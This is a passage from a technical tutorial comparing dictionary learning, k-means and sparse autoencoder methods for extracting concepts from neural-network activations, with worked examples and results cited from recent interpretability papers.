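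Matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest reading, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on what remains. The two readings are 2.6 and 2.2, so it gives the first atom a coefficient of 2.6, which leaves (0, 0.8). It then gives the second atom a coefficient of 0.64, leaving an error of length 0.48. The first coefficient is too large because the first reading also included part of the second atom's contribution. Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting all the chosen coefficients after each choice, and it finds the correct values, 2 and 1, in two steps. Both methods are greedy, so a wrong first atom usually stays in the code.

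Least-angle regression can trace the Lasso's solution as λ falls, starting from a λ so large that the code is all zeros. In the example, the first atom enters at λ = 2.6, and its coefficient grows as λ falls. At λ = 1.6, what remains of the vector has the same reading along both atoms, so the second atom enters. The coefficients are 1.875 and 0.875 at λ = 0.2, and 2 and 1 at λ = 0. Kim and colleagues used least-angle regression for classical dictionary learning, together with its Lasso version, which also removes an atom if its coefficient returns to zero.

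### Updating the atoms

Solving for the atoms and the codes together is hard, but solving for either is manageable if the other stays fixed. Most algorithms therefore start with a rough dictionary, such as K randomly chosen activation vectors scaled to length 1. They then alternate between finding a code for every activation vector and adjusting the atoms so that those codes reconstruct the vectors better. As with k-means, the result depends on the starting atoms and can be a poor solution.

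The method of optimal directions updates all the atoms at once. It chooses the dictionary with the lowest squared error for the current codes, then rescales the atoms. K-SVD, introduced by Aharon and colleagues, updates one atom at a time. It takes the activation vectors whose codes use that atom and subtracts the other atoms' contributions. It then finds the single direction that best fits the remainders, using a standard matrix calculation called the singular value decomposition (SVD). This direction replaces the atom, and the same calculation gives the new coefficients. Updating the coefficients along with the atom speeds up convergence, and coefficients that were zero stay zero.

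### K-means as a special case

K-means is a special case of dictionary learning in which each code has exactly one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, and the atoms may have any length. The penalty is then the same for every code, so it doesn't affect the solution, and the total squared error is the k-means objective J. The two steps of k-means find the best codes and atoms by assigning each vector to its nearest atom and setting each atom to the mean of its assigned vectors.

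If the one coefficient can take any value, the method becomes gain-shape vector quantisation. The atom (1, 0) can then reconstruct both (1, 0) and (1.2, 0) exactly, with coefficients 1 and 1.2, while the centroid (1.1, 0) is 0.1 away from each. The free coefficient is useful when length shows how strongly a concept is present. Dictionary learning also allows several nonzero coefficients.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders as ways to solve the same problem. Each method approximates the table of activations by a table of codes multiplied by a dictionary, both chosen to minimise the squared error under that method's constraints. Fel and colleagues compared three of these methods on the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using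 ten classes with 16,000 images each. The figures below are for one classifier, EfficientNetV2.

| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Zero coefficients | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Atoms at right angles | 0.60 | 0% | 0.41 |
| K-means | One coefficient, equal to 1 | 0.72 | 95% | 0.07 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative coefficients or atom entries | 0.63 | 68% | 0.17 |
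| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes a code with few nonzero coefficients | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Instability measures how much the directions change when the method runs on different parts of the data. The three methods ranked in the same order on all three measures for the other two classifiers.

Fel and colleagues preferred non-negative matrix factorisation, a common choice in vision, as a compromise. Its atoms can only be added together, so a code can be read as a list of parts, without entries such as "minus a wheel". The method requires non-negative activations, so Kim and colleagues couldn't use it directly on their PFVs, which can contain negative values.

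The k-means figure of 95% implies only 20 directions per class, far fewer than the layer has channels. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about dictionaries with thousands of atoms, where superposition would matter.

### The six vectors as sums

The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) can exactly reconstruct the six points (1, 0), (1.2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1.2), (3, 3) and (3.2, 3). The first four points need one atom each, and the last two are weighted sums of both. Clustering the same points into three groups gives the last two their own centroid, (3.1, 3), and leaves a total squared distance of 0.06 between the points and their centroids.

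Any two atoms that point in different directions can rebuild every vector in the plane, so exact reconstruction is no evidence for (1, 0) and (0, 1) in particular. The choice between dictionaries therefore depends on the penalty, which is the sum of the absolute coefficients. This sum is 16.6 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but falls to 16.2 if the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) replaces (0, 1). The diagonal increases the coefficients needed for (0, 1) and (0, 1.2), but the reduction for the two long vectors is larger. Scaling all six vectors to length 1 reverses the result, with totals of 6.8 for the original pair and 8.8 for the alternative. Non-negative matrix factorisation also rules out the alternative, because rebuilding (0, 1) from it requires a negative coefficient.

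Subtracting the mean can help with clustering, but it can hurt dictionary learning. Here it turns (1, 0) into (−0.4, −1.37), and all six vectors then need both atoms. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the best offset for a very large dictionary and a very small λ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activation vectors. The geometric median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean.

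### Ten colours and ten shapes

Suppose a layer represents objects in ten colours and ten shapes, and the activation vector for a red cube is the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "cube". Clustering needs 100 centroids to represent every combination, but a dictionary needs only 20 atoms. With ten sizes as well, clustering would need 1,000 centroids and the dictionary 30 atoms. Each atom can also be learned from more examples, because a colour or shape appears more often than any one combination containing it. If 10,000 vectors cover the colours and shapes evenly, each centroid is the average of 100 vectors, while each atom appears in 1,000.

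A dictionary needs fewer vectors than k-means only if many combinations occur and the colour and shape vectors add together. If every colour appears with just one shape, ten centroids are enough, and we can't tell from the data which part of each vector represents the colour.

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, tested whether concepts combine by addition in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They used pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes, and took the average vector for each colour or shape as its direction. An image's similarities to the colour and shape directions were enough to identify its combination almost perfectly. The colour directions were also roughly at right angles to the shape directions. Colours had cosine similarities of about −0.5 with one another because the mean had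 been subtracted, and three vectors of equal length that sum to zero always have pairwise similarities of −0.5. For pictures of real birds, the average precision in identifying combinations of colour and size was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

Dictionary learning did not use this structure very well. On the coloured shapes, its directions had an average precision of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for k-means. On the birds, both methods scored 0.65. So even when concepts combine by addition, dictionary learning may not find the right parts.

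A combination of concepts can also be a concept in its own right. A stop sign is a red octagon, but it also tells a driver what to do, which neither "red" nor "octagon" does, so a network might have a separate direction for it. We could test this by subtracting the "red" and "octagon" contributions from the vectors for many stop signs. If the remainders consistently point the same way, the combination has its own direction. We can't tell from the six vectors whether this is the case. The last two are each a sum of the two atoms, but at strengths of about 3, while each atom appears alone only at strengths of 1 and 1.2.

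The Lasso penalty favours separate atoms for combinations even when the network represents a combination by adding its parts. If the "red" and "cube" atoms are at right angles and both have a coefficient of 1, the penalty for a red cube is 2λ. A single atom in the direction of red cubes would need a coefficient of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room for 100 atoms, the objective is therefore lower with one atom per combination. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary there is a best solution in which each activation vector uses just one atom, shared only with vectors that lie in the same direction from the offset, so dictionary learning resembles clustering by direction.

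This also affects concepts where one contains the other, as "dog" contains "labrador". Dorrell proves that the best dictionary never includes an atom that is active only when another atom is active, unless the two point in the same direction. The dictionary instead has an atom for labradors that includes the general dog part, and other atoms for the remaining dogs. A missing "dog" atom is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

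### Centroids as atoms

The atoms and the codes can come from different methods. Kim and colleagues run bisecting k-means, use the centroids as the dictionary and then find each vector's code with the Lasso. With the three centroids (1.1, 0), (0, 1.1) and (3.1, 3), k-means would represent a new vector (2, 1) by the first centroid, with an error of 1.35. The Lasso can combine centroids, and 0.88 of the first plus 0.33 of the third reconstructs the vector exactly, apart from the Lasso's shrinkage of the coefficients.

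This method is appealing because each atom is the average of real activation vectors, so a researcher can look at the inputs behind it. Representing an activation as a sum of atoms also makes up for the main limitation of clustering, at least when the codes are computed. But a centroid for red cubes still mixes colour and shape, and the Lasso cannot separate them unless other centroids represent each one separately.

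The Lasso favours long centroids, because a coefficient of 1 on (3.1, 3) contributes about four times as much length as a coefficient of 1 on (1.1, 0) for the same penalty. Scaling the centroids to length 1 removes this bias. The Lasso also allows negative coefficients, which are hard to interpret when an atom stands for a group of examples.

There is older evidence that such a mixture can work well. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, learned dictionaries of 1,600 atoms from small patches of photographs, and trained a classifier on the resulting codes. They tried each dictionary with several ways of computing the codes:

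| Dictionary | One atom per patch | Lasso codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-shape vector quantisation | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Full dictionary learning | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| Randomly chosen patches | 70.1% | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 65.8% | 74.0% |

The figures are classification accuracies. Changing the codes affected accuracy far more than changing how the dictionary was learned. The Lasso codes were not essential, since Coates and Ng got 78.9% with the first dictionary by taking the dot product of each patch with every atom and shrinking the results by a fixed threshold.

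These were raw image patches, and classification accuracy doesn't measure whether an atom means anything to a person. But the result suggests that if the hybrid of centroids and Lasso codes reconstructs activations well, this may be mostly because of the Lasso. A useful control would be a dictionary of randomly chosen activation vectors, with codes from the same Lasso. Kim and colleagues did not include this among the three methods they compared.

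### The choice of λ, and the cost

Increasing λ makes the codes sparser but their errors larger. If the atoms have unit length, any activation vector shorter than λ gets a code of all zeros, whatever the dictionary. Dorrell also shows that adding atoms to a locally optimal solution cannot improve the objective if every error is at most λ in length. So λ roughly determines how much detail can be left out of the dictionary's reconstructions.

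The right value of λ depends on the scale of the activations. If every vector becomes ten times longer, λ must also be ten times larger to give the same pattern of zeros. Using one value for all layers can therefore produce dense codes in one layer and almost empty ones in another. The right value also depends on how the objective is written. Coates and Ng leave out the factor of ½, so their λ of 0.4 corresponds to 0.2 here. Comparing methods at the same number of nonzero coefficients, or at the same error, is safer than comparing them at the same λ.

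The amount of computation is the main practical obstacle when K is large. In the last layers of ResNet50, with 2,048 channels and 16,384 atoms, taking the dot product of one vector with every atom requires about 34 million multiplications, or 1.7 trillion for 50,000 vectors. Matching pursuit and least-angle regression have to update these dot products each time they add an atom to a code, and dictionary learning has to recompute all the codes after each update of the atoms. Kim and colleagues skipped dictionary learning at two late layers because of its "enormous computational cost". The hybrid computes Lasso codes only once, after clustering. A sparse autoencoder avoids the search by training an encoder to produce the code in one step.

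### When the true atoms can be recovered

If activations are sparse sums of some true atoms, a method can reliably find those atoms only if no other set of atoms gives the same activations as sparse sums. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) rederives a classical condition that guarantees this. If no code uses more than s atoms, and every set of 2s atoms is linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the distribution of the activations determines the atoms, apart from their order and scale.

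The number 2s comes from comparing two codes for the same vector. If each code uses at most s atoms, their difference uses at most 2s, and the atoms weighted by that difference sum to zero. Because any 2s atoms are linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are identical. Any two of the pentagon's five directions are independent, but any three are dependent because they lie in a plane, so the guarantee holds only for s = 1. This agrees with the earlier example, in which two concepts present at once gave misleading readings.

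The theorem also assumes that every combination of s atoms occurs, at all strengths, and that there is no error. With 16,384 atoms and s = 10, there are more than 10³⁵ combinations, far more than any real dataset could contain. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may succeed with much less data. But Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual model behind sparse autoencoders places no such requirement on the atoms and so lacks the guarantee.

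A stricter but more easily checked condition uses mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. If the coherence is μ and a code using fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) atoms reconstructs the activation exactly, a classical bound guarantees that this is the unique sparsest code and that orthogonal matching pursuit finds it. The bound allows five atoms for μ = 0.1 and only one for μ = 0.9. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that finding the code in a single step is also guaranteed to work only when coherence is small.

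A weakness of using centroids as atoms is that two siblings can be almost the same, because bisecting k-means gets its last centroids by splitting clusters that may already be tight. The Lasso may then use one, the other or a mixture of both for very similar activation vectors, so the individual coefficients mean little. Learned dictionaries may have the same problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that determine the codes uniquely.

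Theories about sparse autoencoders also make strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that true features are active independently of one another. According to Dorrell, its proof of recovery also requires extreme sparsity and true directions at angles of 90° or more to one another. A layer with C channels has room for at most 2C such directions, so the proof can't apply to a layer with eight true concepts per channel.

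Some concepts may not be single directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a counting task in which a language model represented the count along a curve. A sparse dictionary breaks such a curve into separate atoms, each covering a short stretch. A wider dictionary adds more atoms along the curve, but no single atom represents the whole concept.

Even when the assumptions hold, training may fail to find the true atoms. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known atoms with sparse, non-negative codes. In each run, at most 3.6% of the true atoms had their own close match in the learned dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.95, or an angle of less than about 18°). This threshold is demanding, and other training settings might do better. But these data were made to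 fit the model, and activations from a real network may not fit it.

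## Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns the atoms and, at the same time, a small network that computes the codes, so it doesn't need a separate search for each activation vector.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code, and the decoder rebuilds x from the code. In the simplest design, the coefficient of latent i is

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(x − b) + aᵢ),

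and the reconstruction is the same weighted sum of atoms as before, with the offset b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K.

Each latent has an encoder vector eᵢ, which measures how strongly the latent should respond, and a bias aᵢ, which acts as a threshold when negative. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coefficient is negative.

The original loss, as Peng and colleagues give it, is

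‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K).

This is the Lasso objective without the factor of ½. The second term is the L1 penalty. As in dictionary learning, the atoms need a fixed length.

For example, an autoencoder with three latents for a layer with two neurons might have the atoms (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8). Its offset is zero, each encoder vector is 2.5 times the matching atom, and each bias is −1.5. The autoencoder processes the activation vector (1, 0.1) in the following steps.

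1. Its dot products with the encoder vectors are 1.7, 2.5 and 1.3.
2. Adding the biases gives 0.2, 1 and −0.2.
3. ReLU turns this into the code (0.2, 1, 0).
4. The decoder computes 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1.12, 0.16).

The squared error is 0.018, a relative reconstruction error of 13%. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.12 and the loss is 0.138.

Each training step does this for a batch of activation vectors, then slightly adjusts all the encoder vectors, biases, atoms and the offset to reduce the average loss. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a billion vectors in batches of 8,192, which took about 122,000 steps, and rescaled the atoms to length 1 during training. The program never has to store codes for the whole dataset, which is a large part of why sparse autoencoders scale well.

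### What a single pass costs

The encoder in the example gives the correct code for each atom at strength 1. But if the first atom is present at strength 2, the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6) and the encoder gives the code (3.5, 1.5, 0). The reconstruction is then (3.6, 2.8), and the error vector is longer than the activation vector. Matching pursuit with the same atoms finds the correct code, (2, 0, 0), in one step.

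Better training can't fully solve this problem. For the second latent to stay at zero whenever the first or third concept appears alone, at any strength, its encoder vector can't have a positive dot product with either concept's atom. Because those two atoms add up to 1.2 times the second atom, the encoder vector can't have a positive dot product with the second atom either, so the latent never responds to its own concept.

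In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this. If there are more atoms than dimensions and codes can use two or more atoms, a one-layer encoder can't recover every code, even when a solver could. They call the difference between the encoder and the solver the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads ("amortises") the computation of the search over all future inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also describes a sparse autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding in which the encoder's design limits the possible codes.

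O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data generated from 16 known atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They gave each method the true atoms and measured the correlation between its codes and the true codes. A solver that started from the encoder's output did best. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one. The gap was larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions.

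They also trained three kinds of dictionary, each with 16,896 atoms, on activations from the language model GPT-2 Small. The last column of the table shows how well a language model's description of a latent predicted when the latent was active. A score of 1 is perfect.

| How the codes are computed | Normalised squared error | Active latents per token | Latents that never fire | Median description score |
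|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Solver, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The solver had a higher error than the standard encoder, but it used about half as many latents, so the two errors aren't directly comparable. O'Neill and colleagues also say they hadn't optimised the solver for a problem of this size. Surprisingly, the hidden layer improved both the reconstruction and the descriptions, even though some researchers had worried that a more powerful encoder would find concepts that the model doesn't use.

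A solver helps much less when the atoms are wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data, and tested the methods on combinations of concepts absent from the training data. A solver recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true atoms, but replacing a sparse autoencoder's encoder with the same solver made no meaningful difference, because many of the autoencoder's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. O'Neill and colleagues had found much the same when they learned the atoms from scratch.

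More data did not help the autoencoders either. In a test with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the correlation for classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with a thousand training vectors, while the autoencoders still did worse. But classical dictionary learning also failed with 5,000 concepts, where its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

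Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 atoms. Simple classifiers trained on codes from classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for codes from a sparse autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. Classical dictionary learning is therefore usable at this size, but its advantage over the sparse autoencoder on real activations is only about one percentage point.

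### Ways of enforcing sparsity

The L1 penalty shrinks even the coefficients it doesn't set to zero, as in the Lasso. It also controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. In the worked example, k = 1 gives the code (0, 1, 0) and reduces the error from 0.13 to 0.10. Peng and colleagues describe TopK with a one-layer encoder and decoder as a common design in recent work. The drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for every activation vector, however simple or complex the vector is.

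BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 1,000 vectors and k = 64, it keeps the 64,000 largest coefficients, so some vectors can use 100 latents and others 20. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. It sets coefficients below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. However, it needs a penalty on the number of active latents, which adds another λ to tune.

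Gerasimov and colleagues compared these designs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. They trained each design repeatedly from different random starting weights (seeds) and checked whether each latent's atom had a match in the other runs, meaning an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the activations' total squared distance from their mean.

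| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave the worst reconstruction but by far the most repeatable dictionary. JumpReLU seems to be the best compromise here. With 93 active latents, it reached the same explained variance (0.902) as TopK with 80, and only 3.8% of its latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK. BatchTopK's flexibility made practically no difference.

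In a newer design, the number of active latents varies with the input. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a function called sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining coefficients sum to 1. The scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0. On GPT-2 activations, with 3,072 latents, its normalised error was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for TopK. Part of the gain may come from using more active latents, since the method sets that number itself.

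Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, divide the dictionary into nested sets of latents. Training requires each set, from the smallest to the full dictionary, to reconstruct the activation vector on its own. The early latents must therefore cover general concepts, and the later ones can add detail. The aim is to prevent specific latents from replacing general ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how different autoencoder designs divide up a concept. The paper used an automatic search to select the latents needed to change the country that Gemma-2-2B associates with a city, in three autoencoders with about 65,000 latents each. The search selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU autoencoder, 2,828 in the TopK one and 3,654 in the Matryoshka one. All three numbers are large for one fact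 about cities, and the Matryoshka autoencoder, whose dictionary is nested, did not need fewer latents than the TopK one. But the experiment covered only one attribute in one layer, and the search may have included latents that contributed very little.

### Dictionary width and the amount of data

A wider dictionary has room for more concepts, including rarer and more specific ones. Recent widths vary a lot. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mostly used five atoms per channel for image models, while *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used about 43 for the small language model Pythia-160M.

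Extra latents can't make the best possible reconstruction worse, because training could leave them unused, but the measured error sometimes rises anyway. Wang and colleagues report errors of 0.014, 0.059, 0.010 and 0.055 for TopK autoencoders with 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents. These jumps probably reflect how well each training run went rather than the width itself, so choosing a width from one run of each size would be risky.

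Researchers who only need good reconstructions can train a sparse autoencoder on much less data than those who want to make claims about individual latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four autoencoder designs on 5 million to 500 million activation vectors from three language models. With 5 million, the reconstructions preserved the models' predictions nearly as well as with 500 million. But when a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B was trained on 5 million vectors, only 2% of its latents had a close match in the version trained on 500 million. With 50 million, 29% did.

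Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing vectors that were far apart instead of at random. The latents were easier to describe in 79% of the comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse. One would expect this tradeoff if the data are much denser in some regions than in others.

### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it never fires. Researchers detect dead latents by counting how often each latent fires over a large sample. In the worked example, changing a latent's bias from −1.5 to −3 would make it dead for all activation vectors of length 1, because its reading can't exceed 2.5. Small changes to a dead latent's weights don't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to update them, and the latent usually stays dead.

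One remedy is to restart dead latents periodically. O'Neill and colleagues gave them new random directions every 15,000 steps, but 11% of the standard autoencoder's latents were still dead at the end. Another remedy is to add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Gerasimov and colleagues applied this loss to any latent that had not fired for more than 20 batches.

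Twenty of their batches contain about 164,000 activation vectors. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would therefore often count as dead even if it worked perfectly, and the auxiliary loss might then train it to represent something else. This is one of several ways training can make rare concepts harder to find.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. A "punctuation" latent might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and brackets. Splitting can be useful, but a researcher who deletes one of these latents may wrongly assume that the whole concept is gone. Signs of splitting include latents with similar atoms or almost identical descriptions, and a simple concept that takes many latents to predict.

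Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU latents split more often than ReLU latents, but Hoang and colleagues needed the most latents for the ReLU autoencoder. These are different measurements, so both results could be right, but it is too early to say that one design always splits concepts less.

In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should fire. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may fire for "lake" and "lemon" but not for "lion", because the "lion" atom already includes the part of the activation that represents the initial L.

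The L1 penalty encourages combined atoms, just as the Lasso favours one atom for red cubes over separate atoms for "red" and "cube". In a TopK autoencoder, a combined atom takes up one of the k places instead of two, which leaves a place for another atom. Dorrell proved an extreme version of this effect, in which the best dictionary has no general "dog" atom that is active alongside its "labrador" atom.

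Absorption is harder to notice than a missing concept, because the general latent looks correct on nearly all the examples where it fires. We can find it by collecting examples that clearly have the general property and looking for those where the general latent doesn't fire. If a specific latent fires on those examples instead, its atom should also point partly along the general latent's atom. If the general and specific parts of that atom are equally strong and at right angles, its cosine similarity with the general atom would be 0.71, compared with 0 if there were no absorption.

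Training on more data does not necessarily reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million vectors often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

### The wrong number of active latents

If k is too small, the atoms have to combine concepts. Suppose half of the activation vectors are (1, 0), containing only concept A, and the other half are (1, 1), containing both A and B. With k = 1 and two atoms, the pure dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves an error of 1 for every vector that contains both concepts, while the dictionary of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs every vector exactly. Training therefore favors an atom that mixes A with B, even though the pure dictionary would also reconstruct every vector exactly with k = 2.

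Setting k too high can make different dictionaries equally good under the TopK loss. With k = 2, for example, the pure and mixed dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly. This may help explain why TopK autoencoders become less repeatable as k increases. In the tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902, but the share of latents that reappeared in almost every run fell from 61.9% to 49.9%.

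A lower reconstruction error is not enough to justify a higher k. Wang and colleagues call the choice of k an unsolved problem. A practical check is to train with several values of k and see which atoms stay the same. An atom that splits into two others when k increases may have been a mixture.

### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose asked whether two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same latents. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

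The order of latents in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so the researchers had to match latents between autoencoders. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, 30% were shared.

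The threshold fell between two distinct groups of similarities, one from latents with close matches and one from latents whose partners were mostly unrelated to them. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour, without requiring a one-to-one match, gave almost the same result.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of having a match in each other run, only about 1% would have had no match. So some latents reappear nearly every time and others almost never do. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern with 96 seeds on GPT-2.

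The unmatched latents had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Any single run therefore misses some concepts that another run would find.

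Wider dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose note that in earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders, runs had shared more than 90% of their latents. They conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up activation space but doesn't provide a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

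Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language model activations, given suitable design choices. But this is the average similarity between matched atoms, so it can't be compared with the share of latents above a threshold. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half of the latents would count as shared.

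Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for part of the instability. They found that unstable atoms differ individually between runs but lie in much the same subspace, a smaller set of directions within the layer. They tested this idea on data generated from 100 known atoms in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the atoms confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, since many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

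Removing the unstable latents from GPT-2's reconstructions also had a much smaller effect than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they fired. The instability is therefore less damaging for reconstruction, but no less of a problem for a researcher who wants to interpret a particular latent. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A more effective remedy was to combine the dictionaries from several runs, keep the atoms that reappeared most often and train briefly from there. This gave a stable dictionary with nearly the usual explained variance, but it required training several autoencoders.

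### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder as a way to get a stable dictionary from a single run. An ordinary autoencoder's atoms can lie anywhere in activation space, including far from any activation vector. An archetypal autoencoder keeps each atom inside the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the activation vectors with no negative weights. For the three points (1.1, 0), (0, 1.1) and (3.1, 3), the hull is the triangle with those corners. It contains (0.55, 0.55), halfway between the first two points, but not (1, −1).

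Learning a weight for every activation vector would be impossible with hundreds of millions of vectors. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 centroids, which stay fixed. The dictionary is

D = WC + Λ,

where the rows of C are the centroids, and each row of W contains the weights for one atom, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The strict version leaves out Λ. In the relaxed version, Λ lets each atom move a limited distance away from its weighted average, because the centroids do not reach the outer edges of the data. The encoder and the sparsity rule can be the same as in any other autoencoder.

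On DINOv2, an image model, Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs. Stability was 0.54 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal version, with almost the same explained variance (89.5% and 89.3%). In a test on collages of four objects, the best latent for each object detected it with 94% accuracy in the archetypal version, compared with 81% in TopK.

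The main drawback is the extra computation. K-means has to run on the whole dataset, and training has to learn 32,000 weights per atom. With 3,840 atoms, five for each of DINOv2's 768 channels, that makes about 123 million weights, while an ordinary dictionary of the same size has 3 million numbers.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) raise a serious objection to the stability result. Every archetypal run began with the same centroids as its atoms, so the dictionaries were identical before training, and their similarity at the end does not show that independent runs converge. They trained pairs of autoencoders on DINOv2 and on Pythia-160M to separate the effect of the starting point from that of the hull. The distance in the table is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between matched atoms, so lower is more stable.

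| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

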